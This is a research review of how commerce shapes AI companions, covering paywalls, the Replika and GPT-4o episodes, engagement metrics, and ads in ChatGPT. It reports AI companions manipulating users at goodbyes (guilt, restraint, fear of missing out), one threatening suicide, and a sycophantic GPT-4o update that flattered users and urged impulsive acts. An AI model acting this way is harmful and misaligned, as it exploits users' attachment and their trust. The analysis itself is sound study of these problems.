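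Gneezy and Rustichini offer a more cautious explanation. The original arrangement did not specify what would happen if a parent came late, so the fine may have given parents new information. A mother who had worried that the centre might refuse to keep her son could now see that the worst consequence was a small charge. She might then have come late more often without feeling any differently about the teacher. This would also explain why removing the fine did not help, since she would still remember how mild the penalty had been.

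These explanations are hard to distinguish from the data, partly because Gneezy and Rustichini had only a weekly average for each centre. That average could rise because a few parents were late every day or because many were late once. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) describes a follow-up with the same design and more detailed records. But even detailed records of lateness would not show whether the teachers looked after the children less well.

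The harm in Haifa fell mainly on the teachers, who got home later. An AI companion doesn't lose free time in this way, so a user who feels entitled to its time because she has paid for it does it no obvious harm. The persistence of the effect matters more to her. Suppose a provider starts charging for comforting replies, loses customers and makes the replies free again. Users may go on treating comfort as a commodity if the charge made it one, and they will still remember anything they learned about the provider from being charged. Kaustubh, for instance, might still distrust his companion's affection after it stopped asking him for money.

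## Whether people expect care from AI systems and object when business intrudes

According to Fiske and Tetlock's theory, a price causes outrage only where people already expect communal sharing. People don't feel betrayed when they have to pay a vending machine, because they never expected a free drink. They do expect communal sharing from churches and hospitals, but may not expect it from AI companions. Respondents to the Elon survey were asked whether AI cares about people, but someone who doubts that it does can still think it should.

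### What people think an AI partner owes

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, a short conference paper from January 2025, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults how the two sides of a relationship should treat each other. The survey covered seven relationships: coworkers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. In some versions both sides were human, and in others one was a superintelligent AI ten years in the future. Participants rated how much each side should follow norms of care, transaction, hierarchy and mating.

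Participants strongly endorsed care between human friends and human romantic partners, but often resisted it when one of the two was an AI. Reinecke and colleagues report no ratings for care, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The only figure reported for transaction concerns romantic partners. The ratings for human couples and human-AI couples had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.15, which means the share of participants whose rating fell below any given point on the scale differed by at most 15 percentage points between the two kinds of couple.

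Reinecke and colleagues call this a marked similarity and report a p-value of 1.00, corrected for the number of comparisons they made. That correction reduces false positives but can also hide modest differences. If half the sample rated each kind of couple, a gap of 0.15 would have had a p-value of about 0.02 before the correction. The corrected p-value is therefore weak evidence that people apply the same rule to both.

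The survey seems to weaken the argument from norms, since putting a price on an AI friend's care breaks no rule if people don't think it should care about them. But participants rated both sides of each relationship, and some may have meant only that humans owe no care to a machine without needs. The taboo concerns only the AI's care for the human. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to care for humans without expecting humans to care for it, but they do not report whether their participants did. The participants were also members of the public imagining a superintelligence, and someone who dislikes the idea of a superintelligent husband might still expect ChatGPT to be kind when she is upset.

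The survey also left out the company that provides the AI. Participants rated whether the partners should keep track of what they owed each other, but the user of a companion app pays its provider. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), Reinecke, Kappes and other colleagues ask how the presence of a developer affects people's sense of transaction, which is still an open question.

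### Companions for use and companions for their own sake

People who already talk to an AI socially may expect more from it than the public does. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) asked 467 such people to identify an AI companion and rate statements about their connection with it. Three quarters identified one that ran on a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude.

The statements fell into two groups based on how users answered. One group, which Banks calls eudaimonic exchange, describes an inspiring, fulfilling connection that makes the user better. The other, connective coordination, describes being in each other's presence, a strong bond and "mutual care". On a seven-point scale, users averaged 5.32 on the first group and 4.25 on the second, just above the midpoint. Those who saw the AI as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.90 on the second, compared with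 3.18 for those who saw it as an assistant or collaborator. These averages combine five statements, so they don't measure views on care alone.

Users who scored higher on eudaimonic exchange had stronger practical motives. Banks had expected users who found the connection rewarding in itself to care less about usefulness. Across all the measures, she found two patterns. In the "socioinstrumental" pattern, the companion meets both social and practical needs, but practical motives drive the relationship. In the "autotelic" pattern, people value being together for its own sake, tend to think the companion can feel, and have weaker practical motives.

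Both patterns partly reappeared among another 249 users. They are still tentative because Banks found them after the fact and relaxed the usual cut-off for interpreting them. The patterns describe how answers vary together, so one person could show some of both.

If the patterns hold up, users could react differently to the same paywall depending on why they use a companion. Someone who uses it to become more confident may think of the fee as she would a gym membership. Someone who wants to spend the evening with it is closer to communal sharing and may find a request for money insulting. This is only a prediction, because Banks did not ask about prices.

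### Features that users take for attention

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 users recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions. The users described technical features as if they were personal qualities. To one user, a chatbot's stored memory meant that somebody else also remembered a person who had died. Another complained that therapists are absent when trouble strikes, whereas ChatGPT "was there always". Eom and Renner argue that availability, memory, personalisation and responsiveness come to feel like personal qualities over months of use, as the user and the system build a shared history.

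Companies sell some of these features. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that basic conversation on Replika was free, but a $19.99 monthly subscription let users choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. A product manager may regard better memory as one more premium feature, but a user who feels that her companion knows her could take the offer to mean that her friend will remember her only if she pays.

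Expectations can also change after someone has agreed to a price. One person Eom and Renner interviewed created a character to help with a new job in health care, began chatting with her about other things, and eventually called her a friend. A fee that seemed fair for job training might then start to feel wrong, although the company had changed nothing. Others instead treated the AI as temporary help. One deleted a therapeutic chat after six months because it had served its purpose, and another called Claude "a coping tool" to use until a stressful period ended. The study recruited from enthusiasts' forums, so it cannot show how common each pattern is.

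### The Replika update

On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply, after which the authority could fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, which it had sold as a subscription feature, for users everywhere. When users flirted, their companions now replied "let's change the subject" instead of flirting back.

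Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had signed up before February return to their original companions.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, before and after an update removed erotic roleplay. Before the update, users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they wrote 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day, though many of those that software had classed as joyful were ironic, nostalgic or about ways to get round the filter. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic roleplay probably caused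 the increase.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that software had labelled sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 of the 100 described losing it altogether. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a separate case study by Ciriello and colleagues, which also found that users treated the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed.

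Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. On the same forums, people mourned a partner and complained about a product they had paid for, though the counts don't show how often the same person did both.

In another study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be no more disappointed than if they lost a favourite app, at about 75 for each. The companion therefore differed from other software in how much users expected to mourn it, at least among these users, whom the researchers recruited through Replika's official channels with help from its chief executive.

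In experiments with users of various companion apps, just imagining an update could make people mourn their companion. Among 320 users, those who imagined that an update had made their companion cold rated their mourning at 51, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. An option to restore the old companion lowered the rating to 39. In another experiment, with 302 users, the imagined update was a technical improvement that let the companion talk to over 8,000 people at once and be in love with over 600 of them. Mourning averaged 40, compared with 21 for an update that only improved the companion's language and 14 for no change.

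None of these imagined updates involved money, so grief after the real update is poor evidence that users felt a taboo about money. De Freitas and colleagues also found that people who were more invested in the app, as measured by subscription, mourned the loss of a companion's identity more. If paying had made users see the companion as merchandise, they might have been expected to mourn less. But people who are already attached are more likely to subscribe, so the effect of payment itself cannot be inferred from this finding.

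### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

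OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that it did so for paying users. That comes close to putting a price on a friend, since people who had used GPT-4o for free would now have to subscribe to get it back. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a different one. The aim was safety, but a user could lose her preferred companion when she was most upset. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

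Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first protest, between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. People had named their companions, and one wrote of the replacement, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational assessment of lost capability, an interpretation that fits the first of these users much better than the second.

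Many users were also angry about how OpenAI had made the change. Lai searched the posts for language about losing a choice. Of the posts containing such language, 27.7% also claimed rights, such as a right to consent or to be heard, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced". Language about grief, friendship and betrayal was not clearly more common in posts about lost choice. Word matching is crude and cannot establish cause, but the results suggest that losing a companion and having no say were partly separate complaints.

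Some people were attached to a model and also objected to the company taking it away. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning over a model that felt "like a friend of my heart", and then asked OpenAI to let users choose it again. Wu analysed 61,846 posts up to March 2026 with the help of a smaller OpenAI model, and found that people wanted to keep GPT-4o because of what they had built up with it, because they thought its replacement was inadequate, and because they considered OpenAI's decisions unreasonable.

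### Taboo trade-off, broken promise or loss

If a user saw a taboo trade-off, she would object that the company had weighed her companion against money at all. If she saw a broken promise, she would object that the company had withdrawn something it had led her to expect. If she felt only loss, she would be sad whatever the reason for it.

The evidence is strongest for loss. People expected to mourn a companion that only became cold, even when nobody had told them why. Lai also describes Banks's earlier study of the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app, in which users spoke of deletion, departure or death. Users who thought of the companion as an idea they could carry elsewhere sometimes tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in that app were more likely to grieve as if it had died irreversibly.

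There is also good evidence of a broken promise. Replika subscribers had paid for a feature that disappeared, and a ChatGPT user complained, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." These are ordinary customer complaints that a refund or a restored choice of models could partly resolve. Other users felt that the promise had been personal. Their accusations of cruelty or betrayal by OpenAI were closer to Lange's complaint about providers that invite people to expect commitment.

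People's desire for authority over AI may have added to the anger. In the survey by Reinecke and colleagues, participants wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the AI was the teacher and the human the student. One ChatGPT user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate. This objection is to domination and would apply equally to a company that made no money from the change.

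There is little evidence of a taboo about money. One user who asked others not to hate GPT-5 added that OpenAI's greed wasn't the model's fault, but a few such remarks don't show that greed was the main complaint. The Replika and GPT-4o protests are also poor tests, because Replika acted under pressure from a regulator and gave up something it had been selling, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly for safety reasons. Kaustubh's complaint about affection that stopped until he paid is a better example of a taboo trade-off, though it comes from only one person.

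### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to introduce a price into conversations with a companion and vary what else the user loses. De Freitas and colleagues varied the companion's behaviour and the option to restore it, but not its price or any advertising. Reinecke and colleagues propose showing people short scenarios in which an AI breaks a norm, for example by teasing a friend who is sad. Researchers could add scenarios with a bill, an advertisement or an upgrade offer.

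Suppose a user tells her companion about a bad day at work, and the app shows a price for the next reply. In some versions it then waives the price and answers her anyway. She has lost nothing, so any outrage must come from the price itself or from what the company had promised. This repeats the logic of the story about the hospital administrator, whose hesitation caused outrage even when he saved Johnny. The three explanations predict different reactions:

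| What happens to the user | Taboo trade-off | Broken promise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app shows a price she knew about from the start, then waives it | Outrage | Little reaction | Little reaction |
| The app shows a price after promising free replies, then waives it | Outrage | Outrage | Little reaction |
| A server fails and she gets no reply | Little outrage | Little outrage | Sadness |

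Interruptions also irritate people for ordinary reasons, so other participants would experience the same events while using an AI mathematics tutor. If the taboo explanation is right, the price should add more outrage with the friend than with the tutor. Researchers would also ask participants a few days beforehand whether the companion ought to care about them. Those who say yes should react most strongly to the price if the explanation holds. Replacing the price with an advertisement or an upgrade offer would show whether people object to being charged or to any sign of business in the conversation.

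Hypothetical scenarios would be cheap to run, but people may misjudge how they would feel in a real conversation with an AI companion they have known for a year. Testing real conversations would be more convincing, but researchers should not spring a paywall on someone who is grieving. They would have to use smaller troubles, so they would probably understate how outraged a user would be if she ran out of coins on the night her father died.

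## Whether the pursuit of engagement changes how AI companions treat users

A companion can serve its provider's interests without trying to sell the user anything. Providers track engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, because people who lose interest in a companion soon stop paying for it. If a provider keeps adjusting its companion to raise engagement, the companion may come to hold people's attention in ways that don't benefit them.

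### How a measure reaches a reply

Suppose a company wants more of its new users to stay for a month. It can run an A/B test in which the companion says goodbye politely to some users and asks the others one last question. The version with the question will probably produce longer conversations, and the company may keep it for that reason alone. If the staff keep whichever version scores better after each test, they can make the companion hard to leave without ever deciding to.

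A company can also build a measure of engagement into the chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models, programs that score a chatbot's replies. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether the user would do both. A 30-day A/B test compared chatbots that used these scores with one that did not. Users left at a roughly constant rate, and using a reward model slowed the loss.

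Losing users slightly more slowly leaves a companion with many more of them after a month. A hypothetical companion that loses 5% of its remaining users each day has about 21% of its original users after 30 days. If it loses 4% a day, it has 29%, over a third more. Small differences in how a companion talks can therefore be worth a lot of money. But the count of remaining users is the same whether they stay because they enjoy the conversation or because they feel guilty about leaving.

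Some companies also train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, like other human ratings, can favour agreement. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his sister may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes his side.

Paywalls can also reward particular behavior by a companion. A young woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had an AI boyfriend who angrily blocked her when they argued, so she had to win him back. She got a fixed number of free messages a day, used them up much faster during a quarrel, and then had to pay for more. The company may not have intended the quarrels, but if it tested its companions for revenue, it would have had a reason to keep them. Under a flat fee, as in the earlier illustration, the provider might prefer her to talk less.

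### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Outsiders rarely see how a company makes these choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account, explaining the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. Besides flattering people, the update encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

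OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite their impressions because the test results were favourable.

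OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

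This is good evidence that a measure of users' approval can change how an assistant treats them, and that a company can follow that measure despite its staff's doubts. It is much weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because a thumbs-up is not a payment and OpenAI withdrew the model within days. However, OpenAI's A/B tests also track "usage patterns", and it does not explain how much these counted in the decision to launch. OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it against the training records.

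OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. This promise is more useful than the one about long-term satisfaction, because a user who enjoys flattery may go on enjoying it for months.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and his colleagues, who studied the Replika update, also examined what companions do when a user wants to leave. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that they chose this moment because the user's wishes are so clear. A companion that keeps a conversation going may be giving the user what she wants, but this is harder to believe once she has said goodnight. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they left.

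The researchers then tested six apps. They held short conversations with each companion and, after its fourth reply, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app for mental health and well-being, produced none.

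The average that people usually quote, 37.4%, leaves out Flourish. It represents 374 of 1,000 replies, which the researchers sorted into six tactics:

- Premature exit (34% of the manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%) implies that leaving will hurt the companion.
- Emotional pressure to respond (20%) presses the user with questions.
- Fear of missing out (16%) offers something if the user stays, such as a secret or a selfie.
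- Physical or coercive restraint (13%) describes the companion holding the user back, or implies that she needs its permission to go.
- Ignoring the goodbye (3%) means carrying on as if the user had not said it.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic. The most common tactic, the premature exit, is also the most debatable, since a human friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without being manipulative. But at least 246 of the replies used some other tactic, so even if every premature exit is excused, about a quarter of the goodbyes still drew a worse tactic.

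The replies came after only four exchanges, so the companions were not responding to a long relationship. This is also a limitation, because companions may treat users differently after a year of conversation.

### How long people stayed and how they felt

To test whether such replies work, the researchers built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could press a button to end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

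Another 1,137 adults, chosen to represent the US population, only read an exchange in which a companion gave one of these replies. They rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
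| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than a polite farewell did. The researchers emphasise that people sent up to 14 times as many messages, though the averages in the table give a ratio nearer 16. Both ratios are large mainly because people who got a polite farewell sent almost no messages. The extra time was at most about 80 seconds, which is a small loss to someone who loses it once but might be very valuable to a company with millions of users.

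The researchers asked people about enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger. Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie announced that she had one more thing to say. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every kind of manipulative reply, but not the extra time, probably because an angry answer is quick to write. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the reply about one more thing were more curious than those who got a polite farewell, but they didn't enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than the others did. Whether they had already talked for five minutes or fifteen made no difference.

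The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the participant was polite, and one told Jessie to take care of herself. Only 15% reacted negatively. Many people are evidently as polite when saying goodbye to a program as they would be with a person, even after a manipulative reply.

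A company worried about losing customers would remove only the manipulation that users resent. If it tested all these replies and dropped the ones that drove people away, it would get rid of restraint and emotional neglect but keep the appeal to fear of missing out, which held people longest and did not make them more likely to want to quit.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic, but his own data suggest that they notice it to some extent. Participants rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, though this didn't put them off the app. An abstract for one of his talks, the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less inclined to stay out of curiosity, so noticing gives some protection.

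The researchers paid all these participants, none of whom had used the companion before. The experiments show that a single line can delay someone's departure, but they didn't test how such lines affect a lonely person who reads them every night.

### Ending the relationship

Ending a relationship with an AI companion can be harder than ending a single conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a University of Washington study, draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its replies to her farewell made her wonder whether she should. When she logged in several years later to find old conversations for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

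Another woman wanted to break up with a companion on Character.AI that insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. It answered that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. A user had based the companion on a book character who had a mental illness. She did not know the book and had chosen the companion because it seemed like a gentleman.

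Some people went back to their AI companions without being threatened. One man who wanted to leave Kindroid kept returning because his companions waved and moved their mouths when they talked. A woman visiting her human boyfriend's city got notifications from her AI companion asking why she was with someone else.

The interviews can't show how common such experiences are, because there were so few participants and some had already posted about their relationships online. Participants also chose which conversations to share. But the chat histories make it hard to dismiss the accounts as misremembered, and they cover breakups and jealousy that could not arise in a 15-minute conversation with Jessie.

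### The urge to look after a companion

Many of these messages make the companion seem to need something. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that they draw on two human motives: attachment, which leads a frightened or unhappy person to seek comfort from someone reliable, and caregiving, which leads people to comfort someone who seems distressed. A child can be attached to a blanket, but a blanket can't ask for help. A companion can comfort a user at midnight and then tell her that it cannot bear to be alone. If she leaves, she gives up that comfort and also abandons something that appears to need her.

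People felt the urge to care for machines long before AI companions existed. The Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996, showed a creature that died if its owner neglected it. Karpas recalls how attached adults and children became. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued at the time that people respond to a machine that prompts them to care for it even when they know it understands nothing.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a man who used ChatGPT as a companion. He told it that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, which turned the conversation from his tiredness to its feelings.

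De Freitas thinks this could explain how companions might crowd out human relationships. The usual explanation is that users get enough comfort from the AI to stop looking for it elsewhere, but he thinks they may also give the companion the care they would have given to other people. He suspects that adolescents are especially vulnerable, along with older people who have lost relatives or pets and have fewer others to look after.

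The experiments with Jessie give this theory little support so far. Of the five messages, the one in which she said that she needed the user kept people chatting for the shortest time, and guilt explained none of the effects. De Freitas reasonably answers that people feel little responsibility for a companion they met 15 minutes ago. He predicts that appeals for care will work better on people who are more attached, and that people who feel more responsible for a companion will see less of other people, even after accounting for the comfort the companion provides. Until someone tests those predictions on long-term users, the evidence for the theory is mostly stories like the student's.

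### Companion roles and signs of addiction

A companion that people find hard to leave might be addictive. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to pick out 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and a companion, and to identify the companion's role in each. The companion was most often a friend (36%) or romantic partner (31%), and was a coach in 13%.

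The language model also checked for six signs that psychologists use to describe behavioural addiction. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the companion dominates the user's thoughts, regulates their mood, becomes an object of growing attachment, causes anxiety when they stop using it, disrupts the rest of their life, and draws them back when they try to quit.

Changes of mood were the most common sign and appeared in 38% of exchanges with romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was more frequent with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%) than with the more romantic roles. This may be because people look for a coach when their work or relationships are already going badly.

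These are percentages of exchanges, not people, so they do not mean that a quarter of those who use an AI coach are addicted. The definitions are also broad. One user sent her companion a picture of a burrito, and wrote that his answer left her blushing and distracted at work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, though many people would call it a crush. The language model that identified the signs was 80% accurate when checked against human readers. People who post on Reddit about a companion are also likely to be unusually involved with it.

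Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the signs from what people wrote and did not diagnose anyone. They also didn't compare companies that pursue engagement with companies that don't, so their results can't show that commercial design makes companions more addictive. The results do suggest that regulators who worry only about AI girlfriends and boyfriends could miss problems with more practical companions.

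### Companions and loneliness

People might come back to a companion simply because it helps them. De Freitas, who does not defend the industry, has also led some of the best-known experiments on the benefits of AI companions. He reports that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Participants who used a companion daily for a week felt better after each session, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

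Other trials are less favourable to AI companions. In one that De Freitas describes, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In another, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is some evidence against the claim that AI companions are inherently addictive.

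Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial of extended chatbot use. De Freitas counts it among the strongest studies behind the fear that AI replaces human company or weakens social skills. Its best-known finding is that heavier users tended to be lonelier. However, participants largely decided how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. De Freitas also points out that the trial had no comparison group that went without AI.

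There is fairly strong evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term, but only weak evidence that heavy use makes people lonelier. Neither finding helps a provider much in interpreting its engagement figures. Relief that fades by the next day gives a lonely user a good reason to return, so a companion that comforts people well could have the same figures as one that makes them feel guilty for leaving. To tell the two apart, a provider would have to measure loneliness directly, or at least ask users whether they were glad they had stayed.

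### Whether replies can reveal a commercial motive

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* concludes that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". The researchers had interviews and chat histories but no evidence from inside any company, so "designed" is an inference. A model may have picked up clingy behavior from the novels and conversations in its training data, or it may be playing a part. The character who threatened suicide came from a book, and a possessive character would be expected to protest when the user left. The student's companion ran on ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, which makes it less likely that anyone had set out to build a needy partner.

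Role-play may also account for part of the audit's results. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, which may be popular because they are dramatic. On Replika, they created a new profile for each conversation, so a character written by another user cannot explain why 31% of Replika's replies were manipulative, though its training data still could.

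Flourish shows that a provider can avoid manipulative replies to goodbyes. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, and the chance of that would be about 5% if the true rate were 1.5%. But Flourish may use a different model or different instructions, so its record does not prove that the other providers meant to manipulate anyone. De Freitas and his colleagues do not settle whether the manipulative replies come from engagement training, developers' instructions or some side effect of training, or whether the designers know how common they are.

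Outsiders could learn more by varying what the provider stands to gain. Researchers could send the same goodbye from a free account, a new subscription and a subscription that expires the next day. A model could not learn from novels when a user's subscription ends, so if the companion tried hardest to stop users leaving just before renewal, someone had probably connected its behaviour to billing. Finding no difference would not rule out commercial influence, because training for engagement could affect every user equally.

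Internal evidence would settle much more. An investigator would want the instructions the company gives the model, the reward signals it uses in training and their weights, and the results of A/B tests, including those for versions the company rejected. Having rejected a clingy version that kept people talking longer would count strongly in the company's favour. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update includes some of this information, but OpenAI decided what to disclose.

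The most direct test would be to retrain the companion without the engagement signal and send it the same 200 goodbyes. If manipulative replies fell from 31% to, say, 5%, the signal was causing most of them. If they stayed near 31%, the cause would be something else, perhaps the training data or the character's instructions.

The company might still be at fault even if the companion's lines came from old romance novels. Suppose its staff noticed the lines, saw in an A/B test that they improved retention, and kept them for that reason. On Lange's account of loyalty, the company would have wronged its users by keeping the lines, even though nobody there wrote them.

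## Whether advertising changes what an AI assistant recommends

Advertising brings in a party that the user did not choose. An airline that pays for a place in a chatbot wants the user to buy its tickets, even if a cheaper flight would suit her just as well. The simplest version of this conflict is Schneier's example of a chatbot that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid for it. But a provider can sell the space beside an answer without changing the answer, as newspapers claim to do with their articles. OpenAI says it does this in ChatGPT.

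### The rules for ads in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads "a last resort" (Hindustan Times, *Last resort to reality*, 2026). In December 2025, reports emerged that the company's models could prioritize sponsored content in their answers. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote that ads would not influence answers (PPC Land, *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, 2026).

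OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans carry no ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In March the company announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In November it gave the sales company Aleph the exclusive right to sell ads in 44 markets, according to Monitorul de Galati's *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări*.

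A separate system, not ChatGPT itself, chooses the ads. In that system, a language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for suitable ads. The system then filters and scores the results and holds an auction among the best. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* repeats an example from OpenAI's engineers, in which a user asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might search for shoes suited to hiking, although the user never connected the two questions. If the user has personalised ads turned on, the orchestrator can also use "nonsensitive" information from earlier conversations.

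The first ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. Since November, some have also appeared while users wait for ChatGPT to make an image. One user saw an ad for pet food although his conversation had nothing to do with dogs, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

Most of the rules come from OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders can check some of these rules much more easily than others.

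| OpenAI's rule | Whether an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Only the Free and Go plans carry ads | Yes, by opening an account on each plan |
| Ads have labels and stay separate from answers | Yes, by looking at the screen |
| No ads appear near health, mental health or politics | Partly, by holding test conversations, though OpenAI decides where each topic begins |
| Users under 18 see no ads | Partly, because OpenAI has to predict many users' ages |
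| Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks | Partly, since an advertiser can see its own reports but not what else OpenAI does with the data |
| Ads do not influence answers | Only indirectly, by comparing answers |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT | No, this would take internal records |

Advertisers never see a user's conversation, but OpenAI still uses it to choose the ad. Hindustan Times pointed out in January that OpenAI's privacy policy at the time said the company did not process personal data for targeted advertising, which is hard to reconcile with ads based on people's chats.

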